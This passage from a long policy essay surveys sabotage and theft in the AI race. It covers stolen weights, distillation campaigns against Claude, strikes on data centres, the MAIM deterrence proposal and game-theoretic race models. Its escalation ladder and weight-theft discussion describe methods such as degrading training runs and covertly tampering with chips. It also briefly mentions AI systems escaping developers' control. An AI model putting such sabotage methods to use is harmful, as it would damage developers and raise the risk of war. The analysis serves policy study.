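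As with Soviet espionage, copying alone doesn't count as sabotage. However, some writers treat theft as a form of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because it can help a follower catch up and so stop a leader from dominating.

### Stolen trade secrets

The best-documented theft was by Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he took thousands of pages of confidential information about AI technology for China's benefit. The files described the chips and software that Google uses to train AI models in its data centres. ITPro's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage* adds that he told Chinese investors he could build a world-class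 supercomputer.

The verdict doesn't show how much the theft helped anyone. Under American law, prosecutors in an economic espionage case must prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but they don't have to prove that it did. Google could also keep using everything Ding took.

### Model weights

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that it learns in training and uses to respond. Training a leading model takes months on a huge number of chips, but the finished weights are files, and someone who copies them and has enough chips to run them has the leader's model. The thief can therefore skip most of the work that Soviet engineers still had to do after they got the American bomb design.

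If a follower who is a year behind steals the leader's newest weights, the gap between their best models disappears immediately. The leader may still be better at building the next model, since it keeps its researchers and chips, and the weights don't reveal everything about how it trained them. If it continues development, it can pull ahead again. But if it had planned to use its year's lead for safety work, it would no longer have that lead, because its rival would already have an equally good model.

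In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, identified 38 ways to attack weights and defined five levels of security, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. They concluded that companies would need to invest much more, over several years, to withstand attacks by those states.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes how much of that work remains, drawing on interviews and a workshop with experts from industry, government and civil society. The experts' top ten priorities include tamper-resistant hardware to hold model weights, ways to protect the weights while a model is running, and a policy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging American AI. The United States has not declared how it would respond to either, so rivals may expect few consequences.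 But Gekker and colleagues warn that publicly calling AI systems strategic assets could advertise their value and vulnerability.

Some authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services, which gives them a commercial interest in these recommendations. RAND asked independent reviewers to check for bias. There appears to be no public, confirmed case of a state stealing a leading company's closely guarded weights, so the concern rests on how valuable the weights are and how well states can steal other secrets.

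### Copying a model through its answers

A follower can learn from a leader's model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but most leading American companies forbid rivals from distilling their models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude.

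| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning and grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Using software tools, coding and computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and coordinating software tools |

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

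In September 2026, three American security agencies accused these three companies and three others (Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI) of industrial-scale distillation, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies say distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy and lets them build models much faster and more cheaply. They also think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

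The evidence that copying took place is stronger than the evidence that it was important to Chinese AI. Anthropic traced some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the timing of MiniMax's campaign to the company's public product plans. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

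The advisory's dates also conflict. It lists, among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025, eight months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they place the copying between late 2024 and mid-2025, before Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out.

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the allegations as groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral practice that American companies also use, and threatened to respond if the United States used it as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. Both governments have an interest in having their version believed, and so does Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses.

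Distillation narrows a lead less than stealing the weights would. Suppose a leader releases each model three months after finishing it, and a follower needs six more months to collect the model's answers and train on them. Copying alone would then leave the follower nine months behind, and it could learn nothing from models the leader didn't release. To get closer, the follower would need its own advances.

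Copying also makes the size of a lead harder to judge. Anthropic argues that observers mistake copied abilities for independent progress and wrongly conclude that American controls on chip exports have failed. If so, Chinese companies would fall further behind without access to American models. But Anthropic supports the controls, and outsiders cannot easily check how well the Chinese companies would do on their own.

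Some defences against distillation are closer to sabotage than distillation itself. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, so that the copiers gain less from training on them. A company that did this would deliberately make a rival's model worse. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic has taken a milder approach by making it harder for users to extract Claude's reasoning.

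### Break-ins at AI companies

Much less is publicly known about cyber intrusions. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and stolen details of its technology, though not from the systems where it builds its models. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual. Later in 2024, the company disclosed that a group it suspected of being based in China had sent its staff malicious emails, apparently without success.

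Experts interviewed by Gekker and colleagues consistently reported that states are targeting American AI. Their accounts should be taken seriously because some of these experts have seen evidence that companies and governments don't publish. But outsiders can't tell from these accounts how many attempts succeeded or what the intruders took. Gekker and colleagues note that the American government can usually identify who carried out a major cyber operation, but finds it harder to prove this convincingly in public.

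Public reports of destructive intrusions are even rarer. In January 2025, DeepSeek temporarily limited new registrations, citing large-scale malicious attacks on its services, as its R1 model was making it famous. The timing fits the idea that success attracts sabotage, but nobody has publicly established who was responsible, and the disruption affected customers rather than the development of new models. Georgia Tech mentions a 2024 attack in which Ukrainian hackers destroyed data at a Russian data centre with links to the military, but that sabotage was part of a war, not a race to build AI.

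### Data centres damaged in war

Armed forces have done more visible damage. In March 2026, early in Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. Six months later, Amazon concluded that it could not restore data at two of the three sites that was stored nowhere else. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* notes that most customers had by then resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach.

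RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* judges it highly likely that Iran targeted the Emirati data centres deliberately. Iran's Revolutionary Guard told state media that it wanted to identify the centres' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence operations. The American armed forces rely on commercial cloud services, and Fortune (2026) cites reports that they used Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, during the strikes on Iran. Iran may therefore have attacked the centres partly because AI was being used in the war, rather than to slow the development of better models.

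The attacks may still affect where leading companies build. Iran has explicitly threatened Stargate UAE, a planned campus for OpenAI and other companies that was originally meant to cover ten square miles. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions reports that the Emirates are now reconsidering the project, and it also notes rising insurance costs in the region. An attacker can hinder a leader in this way without hitting the computers that train its models.

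Ukraine's attacks in October 2026 did the clearest damage to AI computing. Its drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's leading internet company, within four days, then one belonging to Sberbank and one serving the social network VKontakte. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) reported that all three of Yandex's supercomputers were out of service. Specialists thought cleaning the equipment could take months and replacing damaged chips years.

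A month later, most of Yandex's services were running again. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026), the sites hit in October held about 11 percent of Russia's data-centre capacity, and full repairs could take up to six months. Yandex had permanently lost about 3 percent of the affected cloud customers' data. The supercomputers may not have recovered even though email and payments have, because an internet company can move everyday services to other sites more easily than it can replace scarce AI chips.

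*'We always respond in kind'* (Hyatt, 2026) reports that President Zelensky presented Ukraine's strikes as an answer to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres. Russia isn't a leader in AI, and the Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race because Russia may be three to five years behind the United States and China.

Russia was also unusually easy to hurt. The Digital Economic Security Lab's *Data centre warfare* (2026) explains that Ukraine moved critical government and banking systems abroad in 2022, while Russian policy and Western sanctions concentrated Russia's systems at home. According to Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), Yandex had practised for losing one of its six large data centres, but not three at once. Spreading work over many sites offers some protection, as it does for nuclear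 programmes.

Russia also can't easily buy more of the American chips in Yandex's supercomputers. Its position is closer to Amegashie's model, in which sabotage makes further work harder, than to Klunover's, in which the victim can make up its losses through work that is no harder than before. An American company with other data centres and better access to chips might recover sooner from the same damage. But it would still lose time if an attack destroyed a large share of its computing power, because its suppliers couldn't replace that much immediately.

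### Is the frontrunner the main target?

The thefts and distillation campaigns mostly targeted American companies at or near the front, as the contest models would predict. But the pattern would probably be the same even if the culprits didn't care who was winning, because the leaders own most of what is worth copying. For example, if American companies held nine-tenths of the world's valuable AI secrets and suffered nine-tenths of the thefts, their secrets would be no more likely to be stolen than anyone else's.

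The details of the distillation campaigns don't settle the matter. MiniMax's rapid switch to Claude's newest version shows that it wanted the best available model, but so would a customer with no interest in the race. An advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI lists 18 models that Moonshot used, from four American companies. Some were old or small, including GPT-3 and GPT-4o mini, so Moonshot seems to have gathered useful material from several sources instead of concentrating on one leader. The advisory covers only the copying of American models, so it can't show how often Chinese companies copy one another.

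Some accusations of theft also involve a follower's secrets going to a leader. In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of taking its secrets to OpenAI, which was then well ahead of xAI in users and revenue.

Sabotage would be better evidence than spying, because destroying a rival's work gives the attacker nothing to copy. The known cases offer little support for the idea that laggards sabotage AI leaders to catch up. Ukraine damaged the computers of a country far behind in AI, Iran attacked Amazon for wartime reasons, and the attackers of DeepSeek are unknown.

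Leaders hinder followers too. Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. These controls are meant to weaken a rival's ability to compete, and they cost American suppliers sales. They therefore come close to the economists' definition of sabotage, although they are legal and destroy nothing. In Gürtler and Münster's example, the leaders similarly try to push the underdog out of contention.

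Counts of public cases can't show whether leaders or followers are spied on more, because the difference in how often they discover and report spying is unknown. Suppose spies carry out ten successful operations against a leading American company and ten against a Chinese follower. If the American company discovers and reports five of its ten and the Chinese company only one, the leader will seem to have been attacked five times as often.

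Even detected cases can take years to become public. Ding began copying files in 2022, but prosecutors didn't charge him until 2024. Companies may keep quiet to protect their reputations, and governments to protect their intelligence sources. Covert sabotage is even harder to count, as Stuxnet showed. The lack of known sabotage against leading AI companies is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has tried it.

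## The proposal to deter AI dominance by threatening sabotage

States may not have sabotaged a leading AI developer yet, but in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think states will do so if one of them comes close to dominating the rest. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, and they call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction (MAD) in nuclear strategy.

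### Why a large lead would alarm rivals

The argument is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Suppose the United States is about to build it and China is not. If the Americans lose control of the AI, it could endanger everyone, including China. If they keep control, they might use it to develop weapons that leave China unable to defend itself. Hendrycks and colleagues mention ways of locating nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, and missile defences good enough to stop retaliation. China would therefore have reason to fear the project even if the Americans made the AI perfectly safe.

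In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney object that superintelligence need not bring world domination. A rival might stay only a few months behind, steal the leader's model, or keep nuclear weapons that the leader can't disable. In a reply beneath the article, someone who appears to be a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* largely accepts this, arguing that rivals feel threatened by the gap between their AI and the leader's rather than by the absolute capability of the leader's AI. On this view, if both sides were confident that the gap would stay small, neither would have much reason to attack.

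But a small gap in time can become a large gap in capability if progress speeds up. Hendrycks and colleagues think this could happen through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a leader that began the recursion six months before its rival would make five years' worth of ordinary progress in those six months, while the rival made six months' worth.

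As in models of preventive war, a rival would therefore have to judge the leader by where it is heading, and the leader has difficulty making a believable promise. Foreign governments might fear that a state with a decisive advantage would threaten their countries' survival, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls "trampling". In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney suggests that the United States could build its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to create a system without that rule. He doubts that it would be willing to limit itself that much.

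Rivals in a tournament stop attacking a leader they can't catch because they can no longer win, but under MAIM they still have a reason to attack, since the leader's success could harm them. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* includes Vladimir Putin among the leaders who would intervene, although it gives Russia little chance of building superintelligence first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that countries with weak AI programmes might prefer outright war if they lost hope of disrupting the leader or stealing its models. If so, a very large lead could provoke the rivals with the least chance of winning.

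### From espionage to missile strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses on a ladder, from the least to the most severe.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages and hacking their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, degrading training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Deleting code, disabling data centres or the power plants that supply them |
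| Physical attack | Striking data centres or power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centres at once, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

A state could start with the milder measures and go further only if they failed. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, but they also think a leader couldn't prevent them. No current defence can protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long, push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and give rivals years to sabotage the construction.

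The proposal includes several measures to stop this standoff from turning into a war. Rivals would explain in advance which actions they might respond to and how, so that nobody mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of a larger conflict. They would develop better cyberweapons to rely less on missiles, and build data centres far from cities. Inspections would help them tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs chatbots. AI systems might carry out the inspections, and could report whether a site complied without revealing the owner's secrets.

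The leader would also have to leave its projects open to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. They intend the standoff to give states a reason to accept inspections, which could eventually let them develop more capable AI without fear of sabotage. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades.

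### Will states do this, and should they?

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes MAIM as the situation AI powers are already in, then explains how to maintain it. Wildeford and Delaney complain that this blurs a prediction with a recommendation. Delaney separates the two in his later article. The prediction is that threats or attacks will prevent the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The recommendation is to try to bring about a world in which the United States and China advance slowly together, each able to sabotage the other.

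MAIM could be right as a prediction but terrible as a policy, if states sabotaged one another and started a nuclear war. It could also be a good policy that never takes hold because governments don't recognise the danger in time.

Following the recommendation would also go against the leader's immediate interests, because a leader would normally want to hide and fortify its most important project. According to the reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, today's huge data centres happen to be easy to find and attack, but states may have to preserve this vulnerability deliberately as the technology changes.

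Supporters and opponents of MAIM would therefore want different security policies. Delaney notes that supporters might not want AI companies to have the highest level of cybersecurity, since rivals need to see what the companies are doing and might turn to missiles if cyberattacks failed. Opponents would harden data centres and threaten severe retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for companies to keep their model weights away from terrorists, so their security would have to stop terrorists but not Chinese intelligence.

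### A different logic from nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list the conditions that make nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. Enough of the victim's weapons would survive for it to retaliate, and the retaliation would almost certainly succeed. Nuclear weapons are very unlikely to escape human control, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney conclude that AI deterrence lacks some of these conditions and may lack the rest.

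Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test, because MAD works through retaliation and MAIM through preemption. Under MAIM, a state would attack a rival's project before it was finished. They compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison makes the distinction clear, but it also shows a limit of the argument, because Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, whereas China and the United States both do.

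Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, regards MAIM's emphasis on preemption as its main problem. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM makes the threat to strike first a policy. A nuclear power confident that it could retaliate can wait when it receives an ambiguous warning. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a country that loses the race to human-level AI would be unable to retaliate, so waiting could be fatal.

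Deterrence could also protect a leader's project, which MAIM would put at risk. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes an earlier suggestion by Baum and colleagues that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure.

### Red lines that rivals can see

A state can deter an action only if its rival knows what would provoke a response. Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI development has no obvious threshold, so a leader could advance in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the red line at an intelligence recursion, in which many AI systems design the next generation by themselves, because they think this would clearly justify disruption.

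David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replies in *Refining MAIM* that this may be too late, because a recursion could move too quickly for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years.

The disagreement is largely about speed. Suppose a rival needs two months to detect a recursion, one to decide what to do and one to carry out the sabotage. If the recursion takes a year to produce superintelligence, the rival has eight months to spare. If it takes six weeks, superintelligence arrives before the rival has detected the recursion.

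A recursion may also have no clear beginning. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that its early stages are arguably already visible, because AI coding agents have become so important in building AI. No government is known to have treated this as crossing a line.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But unlike a nationwide blackout, a recursion inside a rival's data centres might not be obvious even after it happened.

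The MIRI essay would move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Outsiders could monitor these more easily and would have more time to respond. The purpose of the threat would then be to prevent advanced AI altogether rather than to keep its development balanced, which would delay many of its benefits.

Even a clear red line is of little use if rivals can't tell who has crossed it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its computers are doing. Developers themselves often can't predict what a new model will be able to do, and the MIRI essay points out that a model's abilities can grow considerably after the main training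 run.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, worry that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that uncertainty would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is a fair point about the fear, but a state that has prepared an attack and announced its willingness to use it may be more likely to act on a false alarm.

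Inspections could reduce this danger, just as seeing a rival's investment prevented mistaken attacks in the earlier game. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. The MIRI essay calls this circular, because a state would need to know what its rival was doing before it could credibly threaten sabotage. Espionage may provide that knowledge, and Hendrycks and Khoja consider it fairly easy because security at most AI companies is lax. Without that knowledge, a state might have to threaten targets unrelated to dangerous AI.

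### Anonymous attacks

Wildeford and Delaney add that AI could make it hard to tell who was behind an attack, for example by imitating another country's coding style. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on this, because a leader that expects sabotage has reason to hold back no matter who might carry it out. Their reply works for prevention, since a saboteur needs to know which project to attack, not who attacked someone else.

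Secrecy is more of a problem for the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja want early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has gone too far. Yet *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends covert attacks because training runs are unpredictable enough to conceal them. A company that blames a failed training run on a software bug won't take it as a warning. If it does suspect sabotage, its government may retaliate against the wrong country, as victims of anonymous attacks sometimes did in laboratory experiments.

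### Sabotage that fails or only causes delay

If sabotage does not work reliably, the threat of it may not deter anyone. According to the MIRI essay, Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached at Natanz. Developers monitor training closely and can restore an earlier saved version of a model if someone tampers with it. In simulated crises that Abecassis has taken part in, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, which slowed both sides but never stopped them.

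Attacks on the power supply could also fail to shut down data centres. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a study of how American authorities could shut down a dangerous AI system, describes two recent cases in which data centres lost their grid connection but kept running on backup generators and other on-site power. As for larger attacks, Mazarr doubts that either superpower could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

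Rehman and colleagues make the more basic objection that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and the attack succeeds. It may as well ignore the threat, since the attack might fail.

To see how strong the threat would have to be, suppose a project costs a state 100 and would bring it a gain of 1,000 if it succeeded. A state that decides not to pursue the project gains nothing.

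1. If sabotage stops the project with probability s, a state that goes ahead expects 1,000 × (1 − s) − 100.
2. This is positive unless s is at least 90 percent, so sabotage has to be very reliable to deter the project.
3. If the gain were 10,000, sabotage would have to succeed at least 99 percent of the time.
4. If going ahead also led rivals to destroy 400 worth of other assets, a 50 percent chance of stopping the original project would be enough.

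In deterrence theory, steps 1 to 3 are deterrence by denial, which works by making the project likely to fail. Step 4 adds deterrence by punishment. The MIRI essay argues that sabotage probably can't stop a state from getting superintelligence, so MAIM would have to rely on punishment, which is more likely than denial to lead to war. The essay also acknowledges that leaders may be cautious enough to abandon a risky project even when its expected gain is positive.

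Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and it might choose less alarming methods. A delay may also be enough if the aim is to close a gap. If one side is a year ahead and sabotage delays it by a year, the other side catches up. If sabotage delays both sides by a year, the lead stays the same.

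### What if projects become harder to sabotage?

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) discusses deterrence as an alternative to a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive domain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't regard MAIM as a form of racing, because each side's threat slows the other's development. This could provide more time for safety research, but they think the slowdown would be temporary. Algorithms and chips would continue to improve, and eventually a state might build very advanced AI without the huge data centres that make today's projects easy targets.

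They also warn that security may improve faster than sabotage. AI could find and repair weaknesses in a company's software, and better surveillance could catch insiders. If neither hackers nor covert agents could get through, the only threat left would be a missile strike. A state might then fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a powerful model there.

This could happen even if only some projects were well protected, or if one country was much worse at cyberattacks than the others. If a rival fortified its projects while refusing inspections and negotiations, Hendrycks and Khoja would treat that as strong evidence of hostile intentions. But a leader also has innocent reasons to improve its security, such as guarding against the thefts and terrorist threats that *Superintelligence Strategy* warns about.

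Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence. A race without it would also carry a risk of nuclear war, and they don't claim to know which risk is larger. They are also unsure how deterrence would affect the AI systems themselves, since rivals under MAIM would have more time to make their systems safe but also more reason to train them to defeat an enemy.

### The danger of escalation

A state that attacked a rival's AI project could not be sure that the conflict would stay limited. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore fear the risk of nuclear war more than the risk of American dominance. Most governments also now see training AI as legitimate and missile strikes on data centres as outrageous.

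Hendrycks and Khoja expect these attitudes to change once governments understand what superintelligence could do, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They also argue that trying to dominate everyone else with superintelligence could itself be an act of war.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and that an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself rapidly. Taiwan makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, so a race could also make a war there more likely.

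Mazarr's proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", is almost the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also avoid falling far behind, and would hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise propose deterring conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient.

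Mazarr's plan depends on his expectation that AI will advance gradually and unevenly, so that no state suddenly gains an overwhelming advantage. If he is right, rivals can tolerate a leader they can't sabotage. But if AI that recursively improves itself could open a huge gap within months, defences against sabotage would leave rivals with only the most dangerous ways of stopping the leader.

### Putting numbers on the prediction

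Delaney is one of the few people to have estimated how likely the prediction is to come true. He assumes that the United States leads and that China would be the saboteur, and he divides the argument into three premises.

- There is a 70 percent chance that China will expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. By this he means that the Communist Party would lose power or China would no longer be a great power. He thinks China will follow American progress closely, but that its leaders may find such a future hard to take seriously.
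- If so, there is a 60 percent chance that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. China would have a strong motive, but might find it hard to take such a drastic step.
- If that happens too, there is a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying 0.7 by 0.6 by 0.6 gives about 25 percent. The same figures imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down, the outcome critics of MAIM fear most. The table shows how the results change with different assumptions.

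| Assumption | China attacks and the US backs down | China attacks and the US does not back down |
|---|---|---|
| Delaney's figures | 25% | 17% |
| China is 90% likely to expect disempowerment | 32% | 22% |
| China is only 30% likely to attack | 13% | 8% |
| The US is 90% likely to back down | 38% | 4% |
| The US is only 30% likely to back down | 13% | 29% |

Delaney describes the premises as largely independent, but notes that China may be less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. If his last two figures are conditional probabilities that account for this, multiplying them is correct even if the premises are closely related. But if they are averages over cautious and aggressive American governments, the product can be wrong.

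Suppose the American government is equally likely to be cautious or aggressive, and China can tell which. China attacks a cautious government 90 percent of the time, and a cautious government backs down 80 percent of the time. China attacks an aggressive government 30 percent of the time, and an aggressive government backs down 40 percent of the time. Both premises still average 60 percent, but the chance that China attacks and the United States backs down rises from 25 to 29 percent. If China attacked only when the United States was certain to back down, that chance would rise to 42 percent.

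The opposite pattern is also possible, because an aggressive government might frighten China more. If China attacked aggressive governments 90 percent of the time and cautious ones 30 percent, the chance would fall to 21 percent, and the chance of an attack that the United States refused to accept would rise to 21 percent.

Delaney also describes the 25 percent somewhat inaccurately, as the chance that these dynamics will slow AI development by at least six months. His second premise already requires attacks that cause such a delay, so on his figures the chance of the delay is 42 percent, whether or not the United States then backs down. The estimate also leaves out cases in which the United States holds back because it expects an attack, and deterrence works without China attacking at all.

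### Governments have not adopted the idea

Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither the American nor the Chinese government seemed to be thinking in these terms. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there. Most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use was as important as having the best model, and did not expect a sudden strategic defeat.

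American policy has instead stressed winning. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the government called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's September 2026 statement, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Such statements could persuade rivals that they have something to fear. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence.

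Preventive attack has nevertheless entered the policy debate. In September 2026, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that Jacob Stokes, a former national security official now at the think tank CNAS, had proposed that the United States start preparing for China's progress in AI. According to the Chinese outlet Kankan News (2026), Stokes wants the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to assess what intelligence they would need to strike the data centres where China trains and runs AGI. The outlet presented the report as a sign of American anxiety.

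Stokes's proposal, which is not government policy, reverses the usual example of MAIM, in which China attacks an American frontrunner. The country that considers itself ahead would instead prepare to attack its closest rival to stop that rival from achieving AI dominance first, much as Israel bombed nuclear programmes less advanced than its own.

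## Models and simulated games of an AI race with attack

Delaney's estimate depends on how two governments would respond to each other. Game theorists study such interactions by writing down what each side can do and what it gets from every combination of choices. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, does this for the United States and China. In the simplest version, each country chooses once, and both economies grow fastest if the two cooperate. But each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both sabotage. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which two suspects betray each other although both would be better off staying silent.

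If sabotage harms the saboteur at all, this result requires each country to gain from the other's loss. Suppose, with made-up figures, that each economy would grow by 4 points without sabotage, and that sabotage lowers the attacker's growth by 1 point and the victim's by 3. A country that cared only about its own growth would never attack. Now suppose each country cares equally about its own growth and its lead over the other, so its payoff is the sum of the two. The table gives the American payoff first.

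| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 4, 4 | −1, 5 |
| US sabotages | 5, −1 | 0, 0 |

In this example, sabotage is worthwhile for a country that gives its lead more than half as much weight as its own growth. In a contest for a single prize, only the lead counts, so sabotage is worthwhile in more cases.

Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough in AGI might bring, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse. In the example, if a country that attacked alone also got a weapon that added 10 to its own payoff and subtracted 10 from its rival's, the reward for attacking a rival that holds back would rise from 1 to 11.

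The finding about repetition is more surprising, because repeated play often helps players cooperate. Suppose each country would answer an attack by attacking in every later round. This threat can prevent attacks if the chance of another round after each one is at least 20 percent without the weapon, or at least 73 percent with it. A weapon that permanently settled the rivalry would also make another round less likely, and an advantage won in one round might carry over into the next. When countries can strike first, a country that waits also risks giving its rival the advantage, a danger familiar from Powell's work.

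In Root's last version, the countries also face growing shared risks, such as misuse, proliferation and AI that doesn't do what its developers intend. These risks can create conditions for cooperation. In the example without the weapon, suppose any sabotage sets off a reckless race that lowers each country's payoff by 2. Attacking a rival that holds back now yields 3, while holding back too yields 4, so neither country wants to attack first. But a country that expects an attack still does better by attacking too, so each has to trust the other to hold back.

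### Racing and sabotage as the same move

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) sets out a similar game with full payoffs. Two identical countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Whichever builds AGI first gets A, and the other gets B. They have equal chances of being first if they choose the same pace, but if only one accelerates, the other's chance drops to x. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c, which covers dangers such as losing control of the AI or a war between great powers. The first country's expected payoffs are as follows.

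| | Country 2 keeps the baseline pace | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 keeps the baseline pace | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Country 1 accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Accelerating is always the better choice if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

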